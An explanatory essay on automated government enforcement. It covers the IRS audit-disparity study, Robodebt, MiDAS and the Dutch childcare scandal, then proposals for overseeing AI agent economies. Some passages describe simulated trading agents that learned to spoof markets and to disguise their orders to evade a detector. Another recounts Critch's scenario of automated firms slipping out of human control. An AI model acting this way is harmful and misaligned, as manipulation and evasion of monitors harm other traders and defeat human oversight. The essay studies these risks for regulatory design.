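*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of unequal selection. It analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits of them by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Because the IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, the researchers used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They then calculated upper and lower limits on the difference in audit rates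 between Black and other taxpayers. They checked their approach against voter records from North Carolina, where people state their race when they register.

"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and claimants face more audits, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers far more often than other claimants.

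One possible explanation was that Black claimants underpaid by more. To test this, the researchers used IRS audits of a random sample of taxpayers to work out whom the agency would have audited if it had aimed to recover as much unpaid tax as possible. It would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate than others.

The cause seems to lie in what the IRS asked its selection methods to find. The researchers showed that the disparity grows when a model tries to avoid audits that find nothing, instead of looking for the largest sums. For example, an agency might have to choose between these two returns:

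| | Chance of an error | Size of the error | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First return | 80% | $500 | $400 |
| Second return | 40% | $5,000 | $2,000 |

A model that avoids fruitless audits picks the first return, and a model that maximises revenue picks the second. Looking for wrongly claimed credits while ignoring other unpaid tax also increased the disparity, as did limiting audits of complicated returns, such as those with business income, which cost more to examine. These policies steered audits away from claimants with large amounts of unpaid tax, who were more often non-Black.

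The disparity in this study appears to come mainly from the choice of goal, though people sometimes cite the study as an example of a model that learned prejudice from past audits. The two faults need different remedies. Even with perfectly representative data, a model that avoids fruitless audits could select Black claimants more often, and leaving race out of the data didn't prevent the disparity. The IRS had a practical reason for its approach, because it can check a simple claim cheaply by post, while a business return may need an experienced auditor. But a fair comparison has to count the larger sums that those auditors would recover.

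In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates. That September the IRS said it would change how it selected EITC returns and substantially reduce mail audits of EITC and similar claims. Fewer audits mean fewer people are wrongly selected, but halving every group's audit rate would leave the ratio between the rates unchanged. Whether that ratio has fallen depends on the new selection method, and an outside researcher would need to repeat the 2023 analysis to find out.

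### Random inspections

The researchers could diagnose the problem because the IRS audits some taxpayers at random, covering roughly 14,000 returns a year in the early 2010s. Random selection gives every kind of taxpayer a known chance of an audit, including those the model rates as low-risk. The results show how common violations are in each group, and the agency can use them to train its model and measure what the model misses.

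Random inspections find fewer violations than inspections chosen by the model. In the Nigerian customs test, 10,000 inspections chosen by the model would find 9,270 illicit shipments. If officers chose 1,000 of the 10,000 at random, those 1,000 would find about 22 illicit shipments instead of 927, and the total would fall by about a tenth. Random inspections also burden more innocent people, although they spread that burden evenly.

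The loss may be temporary. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (2022), some of the same researchers simulated several years of inspections with data from three African countries. They compared inspecting only the most suspicious goods with a mixed strategy that also inspected some goods the model was unsure about. The mixed strategy eventually did better, because trade changed over time and the extra inspections kept the model up to date. An authority would probably want to inspect some goods at random as well, because the model can also be wrong about goods it is confident about.

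Random inspection works less well when violations are very rare. In the example with a billion transactions, the software misses 1,000 violations among the roughly 999 million transactions it doesn't flag, or about one in a million. At ten minutes per transaction, reviewers would need about 167,000 hours on average to find one violation.

A supervisor could instead sample more heavily where violations are more likely. If it reviews one in 100 of the transactions that score just below the threshold, each violation it finds represents about 100, so it can estimate how many the software misses in that range. It can also add simulated violations to the data and count how many the software catches. Neither method will find a new kind of manipulation that scores close to zero and nobody has thought to simulate. Supervisors still depend on complaints, informants and analysts who notice something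 odd to find those cases.

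## What happened when governments automated penalties and debts?

The best-documented cases of automated enforcement concern welfare benefits and taxes. Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands all used software to look for people who had been overpaid public money, and all three later compensated people they had wrongly pursued. Much of the software was simple. The central calculation in Australia's Robodebt scheme was a division, and the lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, noted that the scheme was "not technically an AI system".

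These cases are evidence of what happens when an authority lets software issue a demand for money and waits for the recipient to object. We can't learn from them how often a current LLM would misread a tax return. A customs authority or a market regulator could do the same. Large companies keep records and employ lawyers, so they would probably challenge a wrong demand sooner than benefit claimants did, but a trader who imports a few parcels a month might not.

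### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the law ties each payment to what the person earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Robodebt scheme instead took the pay an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. It then compared the result with the income the person had declared. If the person didn't explain the difference, the system recorded a debt.

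Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefit. For the remaining 13 fortnights she truthfully declares no income and receives Newstart, the unemployment benefit. At the September 2017 rates, which YourLifeChoices lists, a single person without children got A$538.80 a fortnight. The first A$104 of fortnightly earnings did not reduce the benefit. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 by 60 cents.

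Averaged income: A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Supposed overpayment: (0.5 × A$150) + (0.6 × A$746) = A$522.60 a fortnight

False debt: A$522.60 × 13 = A$6,793.80

With the scheme's 10 per cent penalty: A$7,473.18

She received the amount the law allowed, and the government now wants her to repay more than that. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had a similar history of six months' full-time work followed by study.

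Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. An analysis for the public inquiry into the scheme, summarised by its author on Austaxpolicy, found that few claimants with earnings had a stable income all year, from under 3 per cent of those on youth payments to between 5 and 10 per cent of those on parenting payments.

The same mistake could occur at a border. If a seller sends 50 parcels worth €20 each and 50 worth €300 each, their average value is €160. Software that relied on the average would put all 100 above the EU's €150 limit for the flat duty, and would be wrong about half of them.

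The royal commission into Robodebt published its findings in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a law blog post, reproduces its overview. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of that saving depended on keeping officials out of the process. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

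In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could expect averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. Some of them had logged on and correctly confirmed their annual pay, without any warning that the system would then spread it across the year.

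According to Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Nobody has measured what share of these people owed nothing. Officials found that some owed money when they recalculated the debts from better evidence, but the government conceded that it had no legal basis for any debt calculated only by averaging income.

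### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, pointed out the conflict with the law. The Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, then put forward a proposal that didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way payments were calculated would not change. Cabinet approved it.

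Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began raising the problem with her supervisor in early 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Canberra Times reported that she retired in mid-2017 after her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people had no effect. By then the scheme was sending 20,000 notices a week, newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the main federation of welfare charities had written to the minister explaining the averaging error.

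The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2017), who investigates complaints about the government, criticised the system's testing, transparency and communication. But he accepted that its debts were accurate based on the information available, and ministers cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It found that another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal in 2015. It referred neither official for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

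Some people appealed successfully. Members of the administrative tribunal set aside a number of debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so later claimants were unlikely to hear of them. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice, at its request, that averaging was unlawful, and the department did not have the advice finalised.

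Two court cases ended the practice in 2019. In the first, the department recalculated the debt to nil, hoping that would end the case. In the second, Amato's, the government settled and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

The government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. It paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement, but the royal commission then uncovered documents that supported a claim of deliberate or reckless wrongdoing. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or submit evidence and seek more. Some relatives of people who died partly because of the debts can also claim. The last payments are due in July 2028, more than 12 years after the first debts.

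The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government was never entitled to claim. The settlements alone total about A$660 million, excluding the cost of running and unwinding the scheme.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake and accused people of fraud as a result. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraudulent claims and impose penalties. There were roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). More than 20,000 of the cases were fully automated, and staff had some part in the other 28,000.

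Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. His wages average $500 a week over the quarter. If the agency assumes he earned that amount every week, he appears to have hidden $500 of wages in each week he claimed benefits.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a state review of some of the cases found the system wrong 93 per cent of the time. Its precision was therefore about 7 per cent, similar to the 9 per cent in the earlier example of a billion transactions. In that example, a person could sort the real alerts from the rest by looking at each one, but averaged wages don't contain the information a reviewer would need to do this.

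Having staff work on cases gives little protection when they apply the same faulty rule as the computer. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases that staff had worked on and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of the reversals, about 4,900 cases, the original decision had relied on averaged wages. Staff may have prevented some errors, although the agency may also have given them different kinds of cases from those it left to the computer.

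Some reversals show only that the state couldn't prove fraud, not that the claimant was honest. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which the agency often struggled to get.

Claimants sued in 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. The television station FOX 17 (2016) ran a series about innocent people whom the agency had fined tens of thousands of dollars, and state auditors investigated in 2016. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, but that the notices were so poor that people could not appeal in time.

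Compensation took much longer than the correction. In August 2017 the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The lawsuit continued until January 2024, when a judge approved a settlement of a further $20 million. According to Legal News, a 2019 ruling had limited the lawsuit to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. Just over 3,000 people shared the settlement, according to Pitt Law PC's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, so most of the 40,000 got nothing from it.

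Michigan ordered a $78 million replacement for its unemployment agency's computer system, according to a letter from the agency's director (Dale, 2023). FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement* reports that the agency has also agreed to pay $55 million over money it took from claimants between March 2020 and April 2024 without following the proper process. The agency had stopped automated fraud decisions years earlier, so the software was not its only problem.

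### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the rule for reclaiming childcare benefits did more harm than the software. The benefit covers part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. NL Times (2020) reported that the tax office treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document wrongly or paid too little of their own share. It stopped their benefit without giving reasons and reclaimed what it had already paid. A family that had received €10,000 and underpaid its own share by €200 could owe the full €10,000.

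The automated part of the process was choosing whom to suspect. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry report from the Dutch House of Representatives, describes discriminatory risk profiles, unsubstantiated risk scores, and data that agencies shared unlawfully. A parent could come under suspicion for holding two nationalities. The inquiry found violations of the rights to privacy and equal treatment, but it focused mostly on the laws, the budget cuts and the courts.

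Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019. One couple's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as penalties mounted, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though its other article that month puts the number at just over 1,600. Neither figure measures how many of the children would have stayed at home without the debts.

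There is no measured error rate to compare with Michigan's. An error rate would also miss much of the problem, because many of the parents did make mistakes. The software could correctly flag an underpayment of €200, and the family would still lose €10,000.

The national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of parents in 2017, and a parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020. The government then promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each, but some compensation went to parents who should not have received it. In June 2026, NL Times (2026) covered an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, whose sources put the number of wrongly compensated parents at about 20,000. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. Officials had assumed that their records of letters to parents were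 incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had not received one. This was reasonable given how parents had been treated, but with better records officials would not have had to rely on the parents' word.

### A data match that worked better

Australia had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but had automated much less of the process. Software picked out the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to give exact payment details before the department could claim a debt. In the A$26,000 example, the employer would have said when the job ended, and the officer would have closed the file.

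The royal commission thought these reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money. For the first three years that Robodebt covered, they would have come to about 60,000 files, while Robodebt set out to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from the same years. The older method had apparently found most of the money with about 7 per cent as many cases, so the software was evidently good at selecting cases to review.

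This is evidence for automated selection, and only indirectly for automated penalties, because an officer still made each decision. The commission's overview gives no error rate for those officers. At 20,000 files a year, they would have needed 43 years to work through 866,857, which helps explain why the department wanted something faster. But many of the remaining discrepancies may not have been worth pursuing. Nobody knows how many of the debts Robodebt recovered were smaller than the cost of collecting them.

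### Which of the causes would better AI remove?

| Cause | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong legal premise | An average proves a debt | An average proves fraud | A small mistake counts as fraud |
| Burden on the citizen | Recipients had to find old payslips | Findings stood unless claimants appealed | Parents answered for any error in their paperwork |
| Less staff time | Savings depended on removing officers | Nobody double-checked many findings | Agencies made large cuts |
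| Ignored warnings | Officials had legal advice against it from 2014 | Public criticism grew in 2015, and the agency changed course that year | Courts knew of the harm |
| Weak appeals | A successful appeal changed one case | Poor notices prevented timely appeals | Courts failed to protect parents |

A capable AI system would help most with the shortage of staff time. No model can work out from an annual total of A$26,000 which fortnights someone worked, but an AI agent could write to hundreds of thousands of employers, read the payslips they sent back and calculate each fortnight separately. Compliance officers used to do this, and averaging was attractive mainly because it avoided the cost. Better software would also avoid some of Robodebt's smaller faults, such as counting one job twice because two records of the employer's name didn't match.

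Some employers had closed, though, and others wouldn't help. In those cases an AI agent would have no more information than the old software, and the authority would have to either drop the debt or guess, as Robodebt's managers chose to do.

The wrong legal premise would probably have survived even if the government had used a current LLM. An LLM could compare the averaging rule with the Social Security Act and see the conflict, but the department's lawyers had already done that. If a Cabinet minister had asked an LLM to check the proposal, the text would have stated that nothing about the calculation was changing, so the LLM could have caught the problem only if someone had told it about the averaging.

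AI could make appeals easier. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the system had calculated the debt. An LLM could write that explanation for each person, answer questions at any hour and help people draft an appeal. But the department deliberately left a phone number off the notices, and an authority that wants fewer calls could use a chatbot to keep people away from staff. Legislators and officials decide who has to prove the debt, whatever software they use.

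The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, a plain explanation of any automated process, a body to audit such systems, and access for independent experts to the systems' rules. Such access might have exposed Robodebt early, since anyone who knew benefits law could have seen what was wrong with averaging. The Ombudsman examined the rules in 2017 and concluded that they reflected the law, but experts who didn't depend on the department to understand the scheme would have had a better chance of finding the error.

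More automation could make warnings rarer. Taylor noticed the false debts because handling them was her job, and an AI agent that replaced her would report such a problem only if someone had designed it to. Even then, its report would have gone to managers who already had many similar reports. Robodebt ended when a claimant's lawsuit forced the government to face the legal question.

In the Dutch case, more accurate software might have done more damage. Suppose 1,000 families had each underpaid by a small amount and the risk scores picked out 200 of them. A fairer, more accurate model could have ignored nationality and found all 1,000, but under the same rule, five times as many families would have had to repay everything.

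## How would AI regulators work in an economy of AI agents?

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which automated companies trade with one another until people can no longer understand or control them. In it, software first helps managers and then replaces them, because companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade in materials, property, construction and utilities, and eventually form a self-sufficient "production web". Banks with human staff are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would have audited.

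Customers see little to complain about because goods are cheap and plentiful. Nobody can bring a strong antitrust case either, because that would require showing that consumers are worse off. By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up the farmland and water that people need to live.

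Critch tells several versions of his story to show that the ending doesn't depend on who automates first. In one, the banks automate too, and governments demand frequent, detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to do the same or lose influence. An AI regulator might keep the companies' records readable, but it wouldn't stop countries from competing to have the weakest rules. A government could understand what the companies were doing and still allow it.

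### How much AI agents buy and sell

Real trade between agents is still far from this. In September 2026 Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that people use AI to shop but don't yet let agents control the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026). PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Agent Advantage* reports that 90 per cent of merchants see signs of AI shopping, but that none of those selling through their own sites or apps can consistently trace it to a purchase.

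The best figures are for x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things in cryptocurrency. By 21 April 2026 it had handled about $15 million in 109.6 million transactions, according to Forkast. The average was 14 cents, but most were for less than one cent. Agents use it to buy data, computing power and access to other software. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that the monthly value fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, when there were 2.89 million payments. One obstacle is that with many wallets, a person must still approve each payment.

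Merit's *State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) counts 13.5 million x402 payments in the 30 days to 1 July, more than four times CryptoSlate's figure for May. The difference may be due to growth or to different counting methods. Even the higher figure averages only about five payments a second, while the audit trail for US stock and options markets collects an average of more than nine million events a second.

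Agents' ability to pay has grown faster than their spending. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked public servers that supply agents with tools, as part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. The number of servers with tools that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein counted servers and downloads, not transactions, so many of these servers may never have made a payment.

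So agents don't yet trade more than regulators can follow. The x402 payments are also recorded on public ledgers, so outsiders can count them, whereas in Critch's story digital currency destroys the paper trail. But a ledger shows only that one wallet paid another, not what the agents agreed or whom they were acting for.

Software simpler than AI agents has already caused the kind of problem that worries regulators. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites evidence that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, both in experiments and among German petrol stations. One explanation is that the algorithms stop trying lower prices too early. The sellers may not have made any agreement for an investigator to find.

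### Overseers, adjudicators and people

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to make deals too quickly for people to check them in time. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a system with three levels:

- Automated overseers watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider instability.
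- Automated adjudicators examine what the overseers flag. They can place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while they gather data.
- Human experts decide the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

All of them would rely on tamper-proof records of what each agent did, in a standard format that both people and software could read.

In one of the paper's examples, two people's agents want to book the same holiday accommodation, and one agent pays the other to give way. Both users may be happy with this, but an agreement between bidders not to compete can be illegal collusion against the seller. An overseer might flag the payment. An adjudicator could then hold it, read the agents' messages, and either release the payment or pass the case to a person.

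Even a temporary hold on a payment can do lasting harm. If a third customer books the room while the adjudicator is reading, the first customer can't get it back when the payment is released. An authority would need to limit how long holds last and decide who compensates people for mistaken ones. The adjudicator would have the degree of delegation at which AI acts immediately and people can object only afterwards.

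The paper's recommendations describe a simpler version, in which automated systems freeze an agent or quarantine a transaction as soon as they detect a problem, and the hardest cases then go to people. The separate adjudicator seems worth keeping because it could release a mistaken hold within seconds. Without it, the agent might have to wait for a human reviewer.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to limit how far trouble in the agents' market can spread. Agents might trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If their market collapsed, those controls would slow the spread of losses to households. Some exchange has to be allowed, because an agent that could never buy anything in the ordinary economy would be useless to its owner. One company couldn't make the scheme work alone, because a separate currency would protect hardly anyone if most firms let their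 agents trade in dollars.

The researchers don't present this as ready to use and recommend supervised pilots with narrow aims, such as managing a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. A pilot could show how often the software freezes an agent that has done nothing wrong, which an authority would want to know before letting adjudicators freeze bank accounts.

### Four layers of control

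*Virtual Agent Economies* focuses on monitoring the market. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose a four-layer design that starts inside the firm, with controls attached to each AI model that a bank or trading company uses. They argue that current rules assume a model doesn't change after the firm validates it, while newer models keep changing and affect one another.

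| Layer | Who runs it | Data | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside each model | The firm | The model's inputs, outputs and performance | Slow or quarantine the model within milliseconds |
| Across the firm | The firm | Reports from all its models, with trading limits and exposures | Restrict models or trigger the firm's own circuit breakers |
| Across the market | The regulator | Anonymised totals and event logs from many firms, with public market data | Detect patterns between firms and order changes to their controls |
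| Independent audit | Outside auditors | Logs and signed records | Check the other controls and report on them |

Some of the controls would be AI agents and others would be simple fixed rules. Kurshan and colleagues want the controls to have different designs and suppliers, so that an attacker who took over one wouldn't gain all of them. Only the market-wide layer would belong to a public authority, and the controls that act fastest would belong to the firms.

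Spoofing, the use of fake orders to move a price, shows how the layers would divide the work. Suppose a bank's trading agent places fake orders to sell 50,000 shares, pushing the price down from £10 to £9.90, and then buys 1,000. The agent saves £100 at other traders' expense.

An agent can learn to spoof without being taught. Kurshan and colleagues describe a simulated market in which a trading program, told only to maximise profit, started spoofing once it could place and cancel orders. In another simulation, a generative model learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as those of a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell all day.

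The control beside the model would be designed to stop the fake orders before they reached the market. Researchers have tested two such controls in simulations. In one, they trained a module on known spoofing strategies to steer the profit-seeking program away from similar sequences of orders, which greatly reduced the spoofing. In the other, they set a spoofing detector against the generative model, which eventually could avoid detection only by acting as an honest market maker.

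Now suppose one of the bank's agents places the fake sell orders and another buys the shares. Neither agent's orders look like spoofing on their own. The firm-wide control monitors both sets of orders, so it can connect them and restrict the two agents.

If the two agents belong to different banks, neither bank can see the whole scheme. The regulator's software would combine data from both banks and look for the joint pattern and its effects, such as unusual volatility. In the case study, the software logs the pattern and alerts human investigators if the trading continues.

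Anonymised totals may not be enough to catch spoofing. A spoofer can place and cancel an order within seconds, so a total for each minute could hide it, and an investigator would eventually need the traders' names. The SEC's audit trail, which records individual orders, would work better, though it gives the regulator far more confidential data. Kurshan and colleagues suggest privacy techniques that let software compute results from several firms' data without revealing the data.

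The auditors' role in the case is less clear. They could check whether the bank's controls were running that day and whether anyone at the bank had seen a warning and ignored it.

Kurshan and colleagues did not test the four layers of controls together. They took results from earlier simulations, which tested controls on single models, and assigned them to the layers where similar controls might go. In their account of spoofing, the regulator's layer raises an alarm but does not stop any trades. The case study therefore falls short of the abstract's claim that it shows the layered controls quarantining harmful behaviour in real time. There is some evidence that a control beside a model can discourage forms of spoofing that its designers already know about, but none so far that the regulator's software would catch two banks' agents working together.

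### Registering agents

A regulator that freezes an AI agent's account needs to know who owns the agent, but agents have no equivalent of the surnames and registrations that identify people and firms. Hadfield and Koh compare this with the history of human identity. Ancient China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its people so that it could tax them, and today firms must register with a state before they can use its courts.

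Any agent that makes contracts could be registered to a person or company that is legally accountable for everything the agent does. But the law rarely holds people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have no idea that it will spoof a market. A court might also find that the agent exceeded the authority its owner gave it, and the victim might then recover nothing. Hadfield and Koh conclude that agents may need new liability rules.

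The other option is to treat agents as the law treats corporations, so that people could sue the agent itself. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize. If it held £1,000 and caused a loss of £50,000, the victim would lose £49,000 unless the law also required insurance. An owner could exploit this by giving risky work to agents with almost no money. Registering agents to accountable people therefore looks like the better starting point, even if the law has to change to make it fair.

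A register could also hold a record of each agent's past conduct. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one broken contract, possibly accidental, should exclude an agent permanently. Long records deter cheating, but they can also concentrate business among the few agents that already have long, favourable histories. The authority could go further and license agents for particular work, such as finance or law, and allow them to trade only on approved platforms where it can monitor them.

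### Caps and blocks in the payment system

Registration mostly helps after something has gone wrong. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* suggests using the payment system to limit harm beforehand. Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, wrote it for the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, where employees give their own views rather than the Bank's.

Agents need money to do much in the world, and most money moves through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems. Governments already make these companies check customers' identities and block payments that break sanctions. Denton suggests that authorities could use the same companies to:

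- register the wallets that agents control;
- control more tightly how software connects to payment systems;
- limit what an agent may buy, or how much it may spend;
- flag unusual payments and refer them for further review;
- cut agents off in high-risk situations, under powers agreed in advance.

People could still use their own accounts as freely as they do now. The central bank might hold the emergency powers, consumer regulators might run the register, and the industry might set the technical standards. Authorities could lift the limits if agents turned out to be safer than expected, which is an advantage over bans on developing the technology.

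Denton gives the example of a *Washington Post* journalist's AI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31, including a tip and a priority fee, without asking for confirmation. A limit of $20 per purchase would have blocked the order without the bank or the regulator needing to know anything about the agent's reasoning. Spending limits are therefore much easier to check than software that judges whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious.

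An owner could evade a spending limit, though, by having 50 agents each spend just under it, much as sellers split shipments into small parcels to avoid customs duty. To catch this, the authority would have to add up spending by owner, which requires an accurate register. An agent that controls a web browser can also type its owner's card number into an ordinary checkout page, and the card network might mistake the purchase for one made by a person. Stein found that tools with broad uses, such as controlling a browser, made up half of downloads by February 2026.

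Cryptocurrency is the other gap, because agents can hold crypto wallets under pseudonyms, outside the banks' control. Denton replies that most important purchases still require ordinary money, so authorities can watch the exchanges where people convert one into the other. He also expects large companies, such as the issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money), to become control points. This is a good answer while agents mainly buy small amounts of data, but it would fail in Critch's production web, where automated companies supply one another with materials and electricity and seldom need to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Authorities should therefore introduce such controls before the agents' economy becomes self-sufficient. Judging by the payment figures, it is still far from that point.

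Competition between countries would also weaken the controls. If one country offered accounts to unregistered agents, their owners would have a reason to move there. Governments already face this problem with money laundering, and they respond mainly by threatening to exclude a country's banks from the larger financial system. That threat might work against a small tax haven, but probably not against a major economy that wanted the business.

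### When many agents act at once

A spending limit restrains one agent, but in a financial crisis the danger may be that thousands of agents do the same lawful thing at the same time. Hadfield and Koh point out that companies may use copies of the same agent, so their mistakes would coincide instead of cancelling out.

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, who wrote *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), propose direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of private firms. Such a link might let a central bank's system query forty banks' trading systems about how they would respond if government bonds fell by 5 per cent. A plan to sell might be sensible for each bank but dangerous if thirty of them shared it. The central bank would learn of that danger before any price moved, which it couldn't do by reading one bank's report at a time.

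The answers might still mislead, because each system's decision would depend on what the others did, and the first answers could change once the selling began. The central bank would need to feed the answers into a simulation of the market, then ask again with the simulated prices. It could also compare the systems' answers with what they did during past market falls.

Sometimes the authorities will have no warning and will need to act before anyone understands what is happening, as they did in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell suddenly. Hadfield and Koh put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and say that automated trading probably made it worse. During the fall, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and then recovered most of their losses that afternoon. US regulators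 published their explanation almost five months later.

US exchanges have since extended such pauses. They stop trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly, and stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. The software stops trading without analysing why prices are falling, and the pause gives people time to find out.

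Trading halts are a good precedent for letting software act first, but they support some designs more than others. A halt depends on a price that everyone can see, applies to all traders equally, ends at a known time and implies no wrongdoing. If the software halts trading unnecessarily, traders lose a few minutes. An AI adjudicator that freezes one company's agent because its conduct looks manipulative is making an accusation, perhaps for reasons that the company can't check. The success of trading halts is therefore weak evidence that such freezes would be accurate or fair.

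Even simple halts can backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. As prices approached the limit, investors rushed to sell before the markets closed, which pushed prices down further. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. AI agents could learn to anticipate a halt faster than people did, so an authority should test its thresholds in simulations where the agents are told the thresholds.

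Stock exchanges can also stop trading because trades pass through them. An economy of agents might lack a single point of control, since millions of agents could make private deals through different protocols. Denton's payment controls and the purpose-built markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose could each fill part of that gap.

### Bargaining instead of rules

In all these designs, a public authority writes rules and agents obey them. Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, proposes that people's own AI agents could instead bargain over harms directly. The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the people involved could reach an efficient settlement no matter who had the legal right at the start. In practice, bargaining takes time and money, which is one reason for having general rules.

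Suppose a bakery's machine slightly disturbs the sleep of 1,000 neighbours. Each would pay 5 cents a night for quiet, or €50 a night in total, and a quieter machine would cost the bakery €30 a night. Everyone could gain if the neighbours paid the bakery €40 a night to switch, but nobody would spend an evening negotiating over 5 cents. An AI agent might negotiate for them at almost no cost, and software can already make payments that small using x402. The result could also suit the neighbourhood better than a national noise limit, which would be too strict among warehouses and too lax beside a hospital.

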